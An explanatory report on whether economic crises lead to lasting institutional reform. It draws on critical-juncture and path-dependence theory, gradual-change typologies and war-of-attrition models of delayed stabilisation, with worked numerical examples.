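# Do economic crises produce durable institutional reform or a return to the status quo?

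## What counts as a crisis, a reform and a lasting change

Large changes in law and government often follow economic crises. In the United States, the Depression of the 1930s led to federal deposit insurance and Social Security, and the crash of 2008 led to a lengthy revision of financial law. Many economists and politicians conclude that a crisis is the best chance, perhaps the only one, to replace bad institutions with better ones. Scholars who track such laws for decades are less sure, because some emergency measures disappear once the economy recovers and others lose their force without being repealed.

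The economist Milton Friedman put the hopeful view most strongly. "Only a crisis – actual or perceived – produces real change," he wrote, adding that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". People often date the remark to 1962, as a page from UNDP, the United Nations development agency, does, but Friedman wrote it for the 1982 preface to a reissue of his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He was explaining that such a book, even while governments ignored it, could keep alternatives available until they became politically possible. A few lines later, in a passage that people quote much less, he returned to the book's list of fourteen government activities he thought unjustified. By his own count, only one of them, the peacetime military draft, had ended. He admitted that on many of the others, policy had moved further from his principles.

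Rahm Emanuel's version dates from November 2008, when Barack Obama had just picked him as White House chief of staff. "You never want a serious crisis to go to waste," he told a *Wall Street Journal* gathering of chief executives. The *Journal*'s news report, quoted in Cohn's *The Word From Rahm*, says he spoke on the evening of Tuesday the 18th, though the newspaper's video is dated the 19th. He had already used the line in the *Washington Post* on 5 November and in the *New York Times* on the 7th, according to Barry Popik's *You never want a serious crisis to go to waste*, which also lists older uses by other people, going back to a 1976 article for doctors. Lawrence Summers, Obama's economic adviser, later called the idea "Rahm's Doctrine", according to a *New York Times* article excerpted by The Baseline Scenario (2009), an economics blog.

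In the longer transcript in Global Dashboard's *Rahm Emanuel on moments of crisis* (2008), Emanuel named health care, energy, education, taxes and regulation as problems that politicians had put off for years and now had to face. His cautionary example was the oil shocks of the 1970s. "In 1974 and 1978 we never dealt with it," he had told the *New York Times*, in an interview that Plumer quoted at the time in *Don't Party Like It's 1974*. That is a little unfair to Congress, which set fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, though American dependence on foreign oil did continue.

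Friedman said that only a crisis produces real change, while Emanuel said merely that a crisis makes it possible to do things that were impossible before. Neither said that the change would last, and most of the difficulty is in determining whether it does.

### Crisis, institution, reform, status quo ante

An economic crisis is a sudden and severe fall in economic performance, such as a wave of bank failures, a deep recession, very high inflation or a default on government debt. The United States between 1929 and 1933 is a clear case. Slow decline is not a crisis, however much damage it does. In *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform*, a thesis that reviews the research on crises and reform, Mahmalat (2020) points out that a sudden shock creates an urgency that gradual deterioration does not, so the politics of the two differ.

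A country with inflation of 30 per cent a year is in crisis by one study's definition but not by another's. Mahmalat notes that Agnello and co-authors count anything above 20 per cent as an inflation crisis, while Abiad and Mody set the threshold at 50. The two teams also disagree about whether inflation leads to financial reform. Tornell's rule comes closer to the idea of a sudden fall, because it requires inflation to exceed 40 per cent and to have risen by more than 125 per cent on the year before. A country that has had 60 per cent inflation for a decade would not be in crisis under that rule.

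Friedman's phrase "actual or perceived" raises a harder problem, because it makes crisis partly a matter of perception. The scholar Janet Roitman, whom *History in Financial Times* quotes, holds that "crisis is not a thing to be observed" but a judgement people pass on events. This is partly right, since voters in one country tolerate prices that would bring down a government in another. But if the definition rests wholly on perception, a crisis is severe enough only when people respond to it. Every failure to reform then shows that things were not yet bad enough, and no evidence could count against the claim that crises cause reform. The economist Dani Rodrik made much the same complaint about the theory, as Mahmalat reports. It is safer to define the crisis by the measured fall and to treat perception as one possible reason why similar falls lead to different responses.

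An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what people and organisations may do, or a body that applies such rules. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, define a formal institution more exactly, as a set of official rules with a goal written into the statute. The rules specify who the actors are, what they must, may or may not do, and what follows if they comply or fail to. American deposit insurance fits easily because the law sets out which accounts are protected and who pays for the scheme, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation runs it. The extra weeks of unemployment benefit that Congress has voted in most recessions since the late 1950s are a borderline case. Each extension expires, so there is no lasting rule, but workers and state governments have come to expect the next one.

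Brinks and colleagues separate rules from the organisations that enforce them, so that they can test whether, for example, hiring more inspectors improves compliance. A wider definition of institutions that includes both is more useful for studying crises, because whether a rule lasts often depends on the organisation that supports it. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) gives the example of US airline deregulation, which abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had defended the old system.

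A reform is a deliberate change to an institution. Mahmalat narrows this to legislation that sets or amends impersonal rules and significantly changes how a country regulates its affairs, which excludes laws that rename buildings or grant citizenship to individuals. One of his examples is a Lebanese law of November 2015 that required banks to report suspicious transactions. It is a clear case, although parliament passed it in an unconstitutional session. Cases are borderline when the text of the law stays the same. Brinks and colleagues report that during the 1990s, Latin American governments that wanted more flexible labour markets weakened enforcement of their labour laws without changing the laws themselves. This counts as a reform because it was deliberate and changed what employers could do. Researchers will miss it if they look only for new legislation, or if they follow Wiese, another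 economist in Mahmalat's review, and count a reform only where a legal act and a visible break in the economic data occur together.

The status quo ante is the set of institutional arrangements in force just before the crisis. It is easy to identify for deposit insurance, since the United States had no federal scheme before 1933. It is harder to identify when governments changed the rules in the years before the crisis. Congress removed the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, so the status quo ante of the 2008 crisis is the arrangement without that separation. A senator who wanted to restore the separation in 2009 was proposing a reform, even though the rule was old.

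This report uses "reform" without implying approval, to keep the question of whether reforms last separate from whether they deserve to. Brinks and colleagues allow that a strong institution can do more harm than good, and they cite constitutions that authoritarian rulers wrote to protect wealthy elites from redistribution and that went on doing so under democracy. Friedman's list of fourteen, a milder illustration, includes farm price supports and Social Security, both of which Congress enacted during the Depression. Friedman disliked both, and when he complained in 1982 that they were still there, they had outlived their crisis by almost fifty years.

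### Four outcomes

After a crisis, any particular proposal can end up in one of four ways.

1. Nobody enacts it. Emanuel told the executives that Obama and John McCain had discussed making a market-based system against global warming a top priority. Congress never passed one.
2. Legislators enact it and a later government repeals it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, the health insurance law that Emanuel was calling for in that speech, contained a tax on expensive health plans and a board to restrain medical costs. Congress has since repealed both.
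3. It stays on the books and governments hollow it out, as with the Latin American labour laws.
4. It lasts and works. Federal deposit insurance is still law and still protects bank customers when a bank fails.

A hollow reform looks as successful as deposit insurance in the statute books, but it changes daily life about as little as a proposal that was never enacted. Much of the disagreement over whether crises change anything arises because some writers look at laws and others at daily life.

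The parts of a single law can also have different outcomes. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik called the Affordable Care Act a success in many ways, but one that looked very different from what its architects had imagined. Congress repealed the provisions that some of the economists who helped design the law had thought most important for holding down costs. At the time of the interview, twelve states were still declining to join the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It therefore makes more sense to judge the main provisions of such a law separately than to judge the law as a whole.

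### Three tests of durability

A durable reform is one that passes three tests.

To count as lasting, a reform must still be law after 10 years and after 25. By 10 years, the government that enacted it has usually left office, and by 25, most of the people who remember the crisis have left politics.

To count as lasting, a reform must also have survived a government of opponents with the power to repeal it. In Britain, a majority in the House of Commons is generally enough. In the United States, opponents need the presidency and both houses of Congress, and often 60 votes in the Senate. A reform whose supporters have never lost power has not yet faced this test and should be recorded as "unknown".

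Finally, the reform must still do its job. One can judge this by its coverage (how many of the people or firms it was meant for it reaches), its budget (whether the body that runs it has enough money and staff) and its enforcement (whether those who break the rules face consequences). Its job here means the goal written into the statute, a standard Brinks and colleagues recommend because the wider hopes behind a law are often vague or disputed. If a mining law requires certain practices, for example, one checks whether the mines follow them. Whether the rivers get cleaner is a separate question.

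These tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after a slump a country sets up unemployment insurance for factory workers, who make up 80% of its workforce. The benefit is 100 crowns a week and the average wage is 200. If every worker earns the average wage and is equally likely to lose their job, the scheme replaces 40% of the wages lost to unemployment (80% × 50%), up from zero before the law.

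Nobody amends the law for the next 25 years. Wages rise to 800 crowns while the benefit stays at 100, now an eighth of the wage. Factory workers fall to 30 per cent of the workforce. Ministers cut the office that collects employers' contributions from 400 staff to 60. A third of the employers then stop paying in, and their workers lose their cover. The scheme is still law, but it has almost stopped doing its job, because it now replaces only 2.5 crowns in every 100 of wages (30% × 12.5% × ⅔).

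Brinks and colleagues measure the strength of an institution this way, as the distance between the outcome with the institution and the outcome without it. In the invented country, that distance has fallen from 40 to 2.5. There is no agreed point at which a reform fails, and a fall to 30 would be debatable, but a fall to 2.5 is clearly a failure. By the same measure, a law that requires only what people were already doing has a strength of zero, even though everybody obeys it. Such laws are easy to pass during a crisis.

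A reform's survival under hostile governments is good evidence of durability only if the reform still burdens someone. Suppose that in year 20 a party that had fought the insurance law wins a large majority and leaves it alone. The law has survived its opponents, but by then it costs their supporters very little, and repeal would only annoy people. Brinks and colleagues argue more generally that weak compliance can itself keep a rule on the books, because it softens the rule's effect on those who would otherwise fight it.

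### Two years, ten years, fifty years

The answer also depends on how long after a reform researchers look, and most look early. The organisers of a panel at the Council for European Studies conference (CES, 2017) said that nearly all scholars of reform study what comes before a reform and what happens immediately after it. They named *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) as the exception, because it studies what happens to reforms once they have become law.

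The Affordable Care Act shows how the verdict on whether a reform has lasted can change. In early 2012, two years after Obama signed it, the Supreme Court had yet to rule on whether it was constitutional. At the end of 2013, *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) called it the law of the land but described the battle over its entrenchment as unfinished. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, tried to repeal it and narrowly failed in the Senate. By its tenth anniversary it had passed the opponents' test, though it had lost some of its parts. It will not reach the 25-year mark until 2035. No reform that followed the 2008 crash can reach that mark before the 2030s, so any claim that those reforms have lasted is provisional.

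Judging reforms soon after a crisis also favours some kinds over others. Mahmalat borrows Moisés Naím's distinction between reforms that governments can make quickly, such as lower tariffs or budget cuts, and those that reach deep into society and need years of bargaining, such as changes to labour law or health care. After two years the fast reforms are in place and the slow ones look like failures. But the longer researchers wait, the harder it is to tell whether the crisis or a later event caused a reform.

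Judging a reform later does not always make the verdict worse. The separation of commercial and investment banking dated from 1933 and was still in place after 10, 25 and 50 years, though it ended in its seventh decade. Reforms can also gain force over time. Brinks and colleagues describe "dormant" institutions, rules that officials ignored for years and then began to enforce, with large effects and no change to the text. A reform that has little effect after ten years may therefore matter later, if a government chooses to use it. Some political scientists would add that the years right after a crisis matter more than later ones because they form a critical juncture, a short period in which choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects.

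## Critical junctures and gradual change

Political scientists developed the idea of the critical juncture to explain why similar countries end up with different politics. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan argued in 1967 that the party systems of Western Europe went back to decisions at three "crucial junctures" in each nation's past. In *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier applied a similar idea to eight Latin American countries, looking in each for the period when the state first made a sustained and at least partly successful attempt to support and shape a labour movement. Some governments did this under authoritarian rule, to control workers and keep them out of politics, while others courted workers as supporters. Decades later the unions had very different ties to political parties, and the Colliers traced the differences back to those early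 years.

*Shaping the Political Arena* (Collier and Collier, 1991) defines a critical juncture as "a period of significant change" that typically takes distinct forms in different countries and is hypothesized to leave distinct legacies. On this definition, anyone who calls a recent event a critical juncture is making a prediction about its legacy that may turn out to be wrong.

### Path dependence

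The Colliers linked their account of why such differences last to work in economics. Economists use the term path dependence when an early choice becomes harder to abandon later. Brian Arthur gave the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the more the others gain by joining them, until everyone drives on the same side. A small event, such as a dog running into the road, may have determined which side that was.

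Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen point out in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) that countries seldom left it to individual drivers to settle which side of the road to use. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. In politics, they argue, a few powerful people usually make the choices that set institutions on a lasting path.

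James Mahoney, who studied the political development of Central America, described a critical juncture as a point where people adopt one of two or more options, after which it becomes steadily harder to go back. In a 2000 article, quoted at length in the blog post *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he added that a researcher who claims path dependence must trace the outcome to particular past events and show that those events were contingent, meaning that earlier conditions do not explain them. If a country's banks, parties and voters had already made deposit insurance all but certain before a crash, the crash affected only when it was adopted.

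Mahoney also distinguished self-reinforcing sequences, in which an arrangement reproduces itself for a long time, from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, describe a typical reactive sequence: a democratic government moves to the left, an authoritarian government then moves to the right, and a new democracy settles near the centre. A reform can therefore leave a large legacy without being durable, if its main effect is to bring its opponents to power and they repeal it.

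A reform's survival alone is weak evidence of path dependence. Collier and Munck draw on the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's observation that even when the chance of continuing is high at each step, the chance of continuing through every step falls quickly as steps are added. A reform with a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given year has only a 28 per cent chance of surviving 25 years in a row. If most reforms of some kind do last that long, then the yearly risk of repeal was either tiny from the start or fell over time. Path dependence predicts a falling risk, for example because people come to rely on the reform.

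### Measuring how critical a juncture was

The Colliers identified critical junctures by the legacy they left, while Capoccia and Kelemen identify them by how much choices mattered at the time. Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as "relatively short periods of time" that bring "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade may qualify if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the following year. The probability must be high compared with the years before and after. Researchers have to name the outcome before they can apply the definition.

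Capoccia and Kelemen judge how critical a juncture was by two measures. The probability jump captures how far the juncture raised the chance of the outcome and how close to certain it left it. The temporal leverage is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture itself. They suggest one way of combining the two:

score = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

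P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability once it is over. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps very old events from ranking highest because of their age alone.

In an invented country, banks fail and parliament sets up deposit insurance after six months of argument. The chance that savers will still have the insurance 25 years later is 10 per cent early in the crisis and 60 per cent once the law has passed. The probability jump is 0.5 ÷ 1.51, or 0.33. The temporal leverage is 25 years ÷ 0.5 years, or 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. Multiplying 0.33 by 3.9 gives a score of about 1.3.

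Suppose also that ministers later spend a year reorganising the scheme, finish five years before the outcome, and raise the chance of that outcome from 90 to 95 per cent. That year scores less than 0.1. The original law is far more critical, although the reorganisation came closer to the outcome and left it more certain. If parliament had argued for five years instead of six months, the leverage would drop from 50 to 5 and the law's score to about 0.5. Capoccia and Kelemen think people lose freedom of action in a long juncture because old constraints return or new ones form.

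They do not want historians to calculate such scores for real events, since nobody can put exact probabilities on the past. The score also depends on which year the researcher asks about. With the same probabilities, the invented law scores 1.0 for year 10 and 1.3 for year 25, though nothing about those six months has changed. The formula is useful for making people who disagree about a turning point specify which quantity they disagree about.

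Their model case is the historian Henry Turner's account of Germany in January 1933. Turner argues that Germany could no longer return to full democracy that month, but could have had a military regime. The army could have kept order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. About a dozen men made the decisions that led to Hitler's appointment on 30 January. The regime that followed this one-month juncture lasted twelve years.

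### Crises without junctures, and junctures without crises

A crisis is neither sufficient nor necessary for a critical juncture. It is not sufficient because a juncture is always critical for a particular institution, and a shock that disrupts one institution may leave others unchanged. Collier and Munck report that the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics that the Colliers studied. For the same reason, they advise against calling the attacks of 11 September 2001 a critical juncture. The attacks were a shock, and the critical juncture, if there was one, was the rewriting of American law that followed.

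Critical junctures can also occur without an economic crisis. Capoccia and Kelemen count the adoption of Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of what became the European Union, as a critical juncture for European law. The article let any national court ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges came to see the European court as an ally in their domestic battles, and litigants used it to fight policies at home. The steady flow of cases let the court build up the body of law that made the treaties work almost like a constitution.

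An episode can also be a critical juncture without producing change. If people in power seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it, Capoccia and Kelemen call the episode a near miss and still count it. Their formula allows for this by measuring from the lowest probability during the juncture. Suppose the invented parliament had rejected deposit insurance by one vote, and the outcome is now that savers remain uninsured 25 years later. The chance of that was 90 per cent before the crisis, 30 per cent on the eve of the vote and 90 per cent again after it. A comparison of before and after would show no change. Measured from the low point, the jump is 60 points and the score is 2.1, higher than for the law that passed.

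Collier and Munck disagree. Under their rule, "no legacy, no critical juncture", a near miss is at most an interesting episode. The rule suits scholars tracing the origins of a lasting arrangement, but anyone asking how often crises lead to lasting reform also needs to count the near misses, which the rule excludes.

Hillel Soifer's *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009) argues that a juncture requires two kinds of conditions. Permissive conditions loosen the old constraints and give people more room to act. Productive conditions determine which new arrangement emerges while that room exists. Suppose bank failures discredit the bankers who had always blocked deposit insurance. The failures are a permissive condition, while a finished bill and a finance minister who wants it are productive conditions. If nobody has a bill when the banks fail, the constraints return and so does the old system.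 Even a finished bill will not pass if the bankers keep their influence.

Soifer's distinction clarifies the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about crises. Milton Friedman's remark that only a crisis produces real change concerns a permissive condition, while his next point, that the actions taken depend on the ideas lying around, concerns a productive one. *Critical Junctures*, a handbook chapter by Capoccia, summarises the work of the political scientist Mark Blyth, who gives ideas the most weight. He argues that powerful groups persuade others what kind of crisis they are in, and therefore which institutions would end it. In his account, the state won this contest in the 1930s, and business won it in the 1970s by persuading others that inflation was the main problem.

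### Change without a turning point

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen doubt that lasting change usually requires a sudden upheaval. In *Institutional change in advanced political economies*, the introduction to their book *Beyond Continuity* (2005), they argue that existing theories tend to understate how much rich democracies are changing, or to dismiss the changes as minor adjustments that preserve the old system. A slow transformation looks like stability to a scholar who expects long stable periods between short upheavals. Streeck, Thelen and Mahoney describe four ways that gradual change happens.

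In displacement, existing but subordinate rules gradually take over from the dominant ones. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of the book, gives the example of market liberalisation in the 1980s, when market principles that had long existed in the liberalising economies became dominant.

In layering, reformers add new elements to an institution without removing the old ones. Mahoney and Thelen (2009), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, discuss the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish but never did. In 1958 a Conservative government added members appointed for life alongside the hereditary ones, so later reformers could remove most of the hereditary members without closing the chamber.

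Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. Jacob Hacker wrote a chapter on drift in the American welfare state for Streeck and Thelen's book. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $5.15 an hour from 1997 to 2007, while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The lowest-paid workers lost a good part of the law's protection even though its text had not changed.

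In conversion, people turn an existing institution to a new purpose. Thelen's best-known case is German apprenticeship. A law of 1897 gave organisations of craftsmen the power to supervise training, partly because a conservative government wanted a loyal class of small employers to counter the socialist labour movement. Over the following century, industrial firms and trade unions took over much of the system and made it central to their cooperation.

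Part of the disagreement concerns what an institution is. Theorists of path dependence tend to see a settled arrangement that people have reasons to keep. The gradualists see an arena in which groups go on fighting over what the rules mean, so they give the founding moment no special importance. Capoccia replies in a separate article that the founding rules affect how the later fight goes. Those who control the timing of reform, for instance, can delay, channel or stop pressure from below. This reply is strong in cases like the House of Lords, where the government of the day decided when to raise the question, but weaker for drift, because drift requires only inaction.

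Streeck and Thelen accept that some institutions change in bursts, and Capoccia and Kelemen accept that an incremental process can transform an institution. But the two explanations compete to account for any single outcome. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, Laura García-Montoya and James Mahoney (2019) define a critical event as an unexpected event that is nearly necessary or nearly sufficient for the outcome. A gradualist explanation instead attributes the outcome to many small, unremarkable causes that push in the same direction.

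Evidence about what would otherwise have happened helps to distinguish a critical juncture from gradual change. If the same decision would probably have come a little later, it was not a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen use this argument against treating two European Court of Justice rulings as a critical juncture. The court held in 1963 that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and in 1964 that it overrides national law. The court had a standing interest in expanding its power and a steady supply of cases, so it could have made the same rulings in another year. The doctrines also took until 1979 to become established across the member states, which is very long for a juncture.

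A researcher can also check whether an arrangement outlives its original cause. Collier and Munck warn that a constant cause, which produces the same result every year, can be mistaken for the legacy of a critical juncture. For example, Latin American workers in isolated mines and oilfields were often quick to strike. Where such workers were numerous, decades of militancy may be due more to where they worked than to any bargain between governments and unions. Likewise, if a banking law passed in a crisis keeps its force only while people still fear bank runs, the fear is sustaining it. The juncture explanation is stronger when the law keeps its force after that fear has faded.

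Timing is a third kind of evidence. Researchers can track a reform's coverage, budget and enforcement year by year. A large jump within a year or two, followed by little change, fits a critical juncture, while a steady shift over many years fits gradual change. Many reforms will show both. The federal minimum wage exists because Congress created it in 1938, but its real value in 2007 owed a great deal to drift. The better explanation therefore depends on whether a researcher is studying the minimum wage's existence or its value.

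### Objections to the concept

Scholars disagree about how soon a change can be called a critical juncture. Kenneth Roberts argues that Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s qualify because they reshaped the region's party systems. Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman replied in 2017 that it was too early to tell, since later events might undo the pattern. In a reactive sequence, where each event is a response to the one before, it is easy to mistake one step for the final result. Timothy Scully warns of "false positives", as Orfeo Fioretos notes in a 2023 review of *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a collection of essays on the method.

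Capoccia and Kelemen's definition only partly solves this problem. Observers can sometimes tell at the time that more options than usual are open and that a few people's decisions matter a great deal, but they cannot know how long the effects will last.

Fioretos raises the related problem that every juncture has an earlier one that might explain it, so it is hard to say how far back to go. Gerardo Munck proposes stopping where something qualitatively new separates one period from the next. This gives researchers a starting point, though those with different interests will see novelty in different places.

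A deeper objection is that the real causes of institutional change often predate the crisis. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argue that differences between countries before a common shock explain much of their divergence after it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in their work on why nations grow rich or stay poor, likewise argue that critical junctures magnify small differences in existing institutions. If they are right, two countries that come out of the same depression with different welfare systems may have entered it with different parties, unions and civil services, and the choices made during the slump may explain little of the difference.

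Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often exist for a long time without producing change. His example is Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which overhauled parliamentary elections. People had demanded such reform since the mid-eighteenth century, more in hard times and less in prosperous ones. Ertman gives great weight to the personal choices of the politicians Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington in explaining why the old system gave way between 1827 and 1835. Stathis Kalyvas found something similar in his work on Europe's religious parties. France had the right structural conditions for such a party, but none formed. Where these parties did form, neither the Catholic Church nor conservative politicians had wanted them.

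These replies depend on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Historians have long distrusted counterfactuals, and Capoccia and Kelemen accept that such claims need rules. The alternative should be one that the people involved had and considered, ideally one they only narrowly rejected. It should change as little else as possible, and it should not project so far into the future that other conditions could not have stayed the same. Letters and minutes often record the options people rejected as fully as the ones they chose. Turner's argument that Germany could have come under a military regime meets these conditions fairly well, because he could show from documents who was free to decide what.

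Counterfactuals about the months after a crisis are much safer than counterfactuals about the next quarter-century, the period over which the durability of reform must be judged. Comparing countries helps, because one may have taken an option that another considered and rejected. But the cases may not be independent, because a government that faces its crisis later may have learned from the earlier one.

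Structural causes and choices can also both shape outcomes. Capoccia and Kelemen hold that earlier conditions set the range of options and that people then choose within it. Collier and Munck report Thad Dunning's advice that scholars study a case before deciding how much weight to give each, because those who define junctures as moments of free choice will tend to find free choice. This seems right, and it means that calling a period a critical juncture does not by itself show that the crisis, or the people who governed during it, caused what came next.

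Some crises lead to no settled path. The political scientist Michael Bernhard asked whether chronic instability can count as the legacy of a critical juncture. Collier and Munck answer that it sometimes can, and point to Argentina between the 1950s and the 1970s. The rise of Juan Perón's movement in the 1940s had created a lasting political conflict that Guillermo O'Donnell called an "impossible game". Governments kept changing, but the structure of the conflict stayed the same. Collier and Munck's answer is fair as long as the researcher can describe the recurring pattern. Otherwise, both stability and instability would confirm that a juncture had occurred, and no outcome could refute it. Even if the instability counts as a legacy, a reform undone in one of the recurring upheavals has not lasted.

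Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo explain why reforms of any kind struggle to last in countries where governments have often overturned or ignored rules. People invest in an institution, by learning its procedures or building a business around it, when they expect it to stay and expect officials to enforce it. These investments make the institution harder to replace. In these countries, people hold back, so the next government can easily scrap the rules. Levitsky and Murillo therefore think that theories based on the history of rich democracies apply poorly to much of the developing world.

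## Why a crisis might break political deadlock

Economists have tried to explain how a crisis might create what Hillel Soifer calls permissive conditions, which loosen old constraints on change. They start from the puzzle that countries often stick for years with policies that most people can see are failing, and some repeat the same mistake. According to Rodrik's 1996 survey, *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, Turkey went through four cycles of boom and bust in about four decades. Why a crisis should end such a deadlock depends on what sustains it.

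### Mistaken beliefs and strong interest groups

Governments may keep bad policies because they believe in them, an explanation economists associate with Arnold Harberger. It assumes that people support a policy as long as they think it works, and that they can blame bad luck for ordinary bad results but not for disastrous ones. If so, a severe crisis will change minds that a mild one would not.

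A hypothetical example shows why the severity of a crisis matters. Suppose people are 80 per cent sure that their government's policies are sound. Inflation passes 20 per cent in three years out of ten under sound policies and in five out of ten under unsound ones. After one such year, a person who weighs the evidence correctly is still 71 per cent sure. Inflation above 1,000 per cent is much stronger evidence if it occurs in one year out of 100 under sound policies and one in ten under unsound ones. A single year of it would reduce that person's confidence from 80 to 29 per cent.

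Turkey's repeated cycles fit this explanation poorly. Rodrik suggests that individuals may learn while organisations do not, so each generation repeats the mistakes of the last. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis. Governments in developing countries typically responded to the debt crisis of the 1980s by tightening trade restrictions, and opened their markets only later. Even Chile, which had already opened up, raised its tariff for a time.

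Mancur Olson, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), blamed political deadlock on organised interests. Small groups with a narrow interest, such as the firms in one industry, organise more easily than consumers or taxpayers do. In a stable country these groups accumulate over decades. Each gains more by defending its share of national income than by helping to enlarge the total, so each resists change. Olson concluded that a country can change fastest after an upheaval has destroyed such groups, and he contrasted West Germany and Japan after 1945 with Britain, where the old organisations had survived.

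But Olson's upheavals were wars, occupations and dictatorships, and a recession rarely destroys a trade association. It may cut the association's income, but it also gives the members more to fight for. Campos and Nugent (2011) argue in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* that political crises are the stronger cause of reform because they break up existing coalitions and can force one group to accept a larger share of the cost. In their view, an economic crisis matters mainly if it brings down a government or shifts power in some other way.

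Rodrik describes how a reform can get past interest groups that are as strong as ever. He measures political difficulty by the amount of income a reform shifts between groups for each peso it adds to the economy. Under reasonable assumptions, removing a 50 per cent import tariff shifts five pesos for every peso gained. For example, in an economy of 1,000 pesos, such a reform might shift 10 pesos and add 2. During very high inflation, a government can combine the tariff cut with a plan to end the inflation, which would raise everyone's income by a tenth. The package still shifts 10 pesos, but it now adds 102, so the ratio falls from five to about 0.1. Protected industries would prefer the inflation plan alone, but the government does not offer them that choice.

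This works only if everyone gains from ending the inflation and nobody disputes who pays for it. People often disagree about who should pay, which can cause deadlock even when nobody is mistaken about policy.

### The war of attrition

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989; final version 1991), Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen adapt a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize and both are harmed for as long as the fight lasts. In their version, the contestants are social groups, and the government is running a deficit that it covers partly by printing money. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but whichever group gives in first will pay most of the increase. Each group therefore waits, while inflation from the printed money hurts them all.

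Each group has reason to hope that the other will give in first, because it knows how much it is losing from the inflation but not how much the other is losing. If both knew which group was losing more, that group would give in at once, because holding out would only add to its losses.

Alesina and Drazen point to several European countries after the First World War. In France, Germany and Italy, left and right agreed that the deficits had to end, but the left wanted taxes on capital and steeper income taxes, while the right wanted proportional and indirect taxes. France finally stabilised its currency in 1926 with a programme much like one that Raymond Poincaré had put forward in 1924. Britain moved quickly because the Conservatives were dominant and could choose terms that suited their own voters. Israel ended its high inflation in July 1985, under a national unity government, with many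 measures that earlier governments had rejected. If the groups had been waiting each other out, we would expect a country to eventually accept terms it had once refused.

A simplified version has two identical groups, each of which loses k for every month without reform. The group that gives in pays G more than the other. Holding out for another month costs a group k but saves it G if its rival gives in during that month. A group would therefore hold out if its rival's chance of giving in that month were above k/G, and give in immediately if it were below. In equilibrium, each group gives in at a rate of k/G a month. With two groups, the deadlock ends at a rate of 2k/G, and the expected delay is G/(2k) months.

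With G = 50 and k = 1, each group has a 2 per cent chance of giving in each month, and the expected delay is 25 months. If a crisis raises k to 5, the expected delay falls to 5 months. This is the main reason the economists think crises cause reform.

But the faster reform does not leave the groups better off. Before the crisis, two groups each losing 1 a month for 25 months lose 50 between them. During the crisis, each loses 5 a month for 5 months, so together they still lose 50. The total expected loss from waiting is G whatever the value of k, because a higher monthly loss shortens the standoff in exact proportion. Each group expects to bear half of that loss, or 25, and has an even chance of paying the extra 50, so it expects to lose 50 in all, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

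Reducing G helps much more. If the two sides agreed on a fairer split that cut G from 50 to 10, the delay would fall to 5 months without a crisis, and the waste would fall to 10. In Alesina and Drazen's full model, a country that shares the burden equally reforms immediately. Rodrik objects that their model takes the split as given, when governments can surely redesign the package or compensate the losers. This is a gap in the model, although the long quarrels in France and Germany suggest that agreeing on a split is the hard part.

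The group that gives in may be the weaker one rather than the one with the worse case. Alesina and Drazen observe that the burden of successful stabilisations often falls on the lower classes. Poorer people have fewer ways to protect their savings from inflation. Rodrik describes a model by Raúl Labán and Federico Sturzenegger in which the rich move their money to bank accounts in Miami. This speeds up inflation and leaves the poor to bear more of it, until they accept terms they had earlier refused.

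### When a crisis leaves a country better off

In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1990, published 1993), Drazen and Grilli make the stronger claim that a crisis can raise welfare. They agree that changing how painful inflation is achieves little by itself. Indexation, which raises wages and other payments automatically with prices, makes inflation easier to live with. In their model it delays reform but leaves expected welfare unchanged, much as changing k leaves the total waste at G.

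Models in which a crisis brings a gain start from a country where political conflict has blocked a reform that would leave it better off. Suppose that each of two groups will lose 30 over the coming years under the status quo. A reform would end those losses but impose a loss of 40 on whichever group gives in. Neither group will accept a loss of 40 to avoid a loss of 30, so the deadlock never ends, even though the reform would cut their combined loss from 60 to 40.

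Then inflation rises sharply. One group is much more exposed to it than the other, and holding out would now cost that group far more than 40, so it gives in after the crisis has cost each group 5. The total cost is 50 instead of 60, which leaves the country better off by 10.

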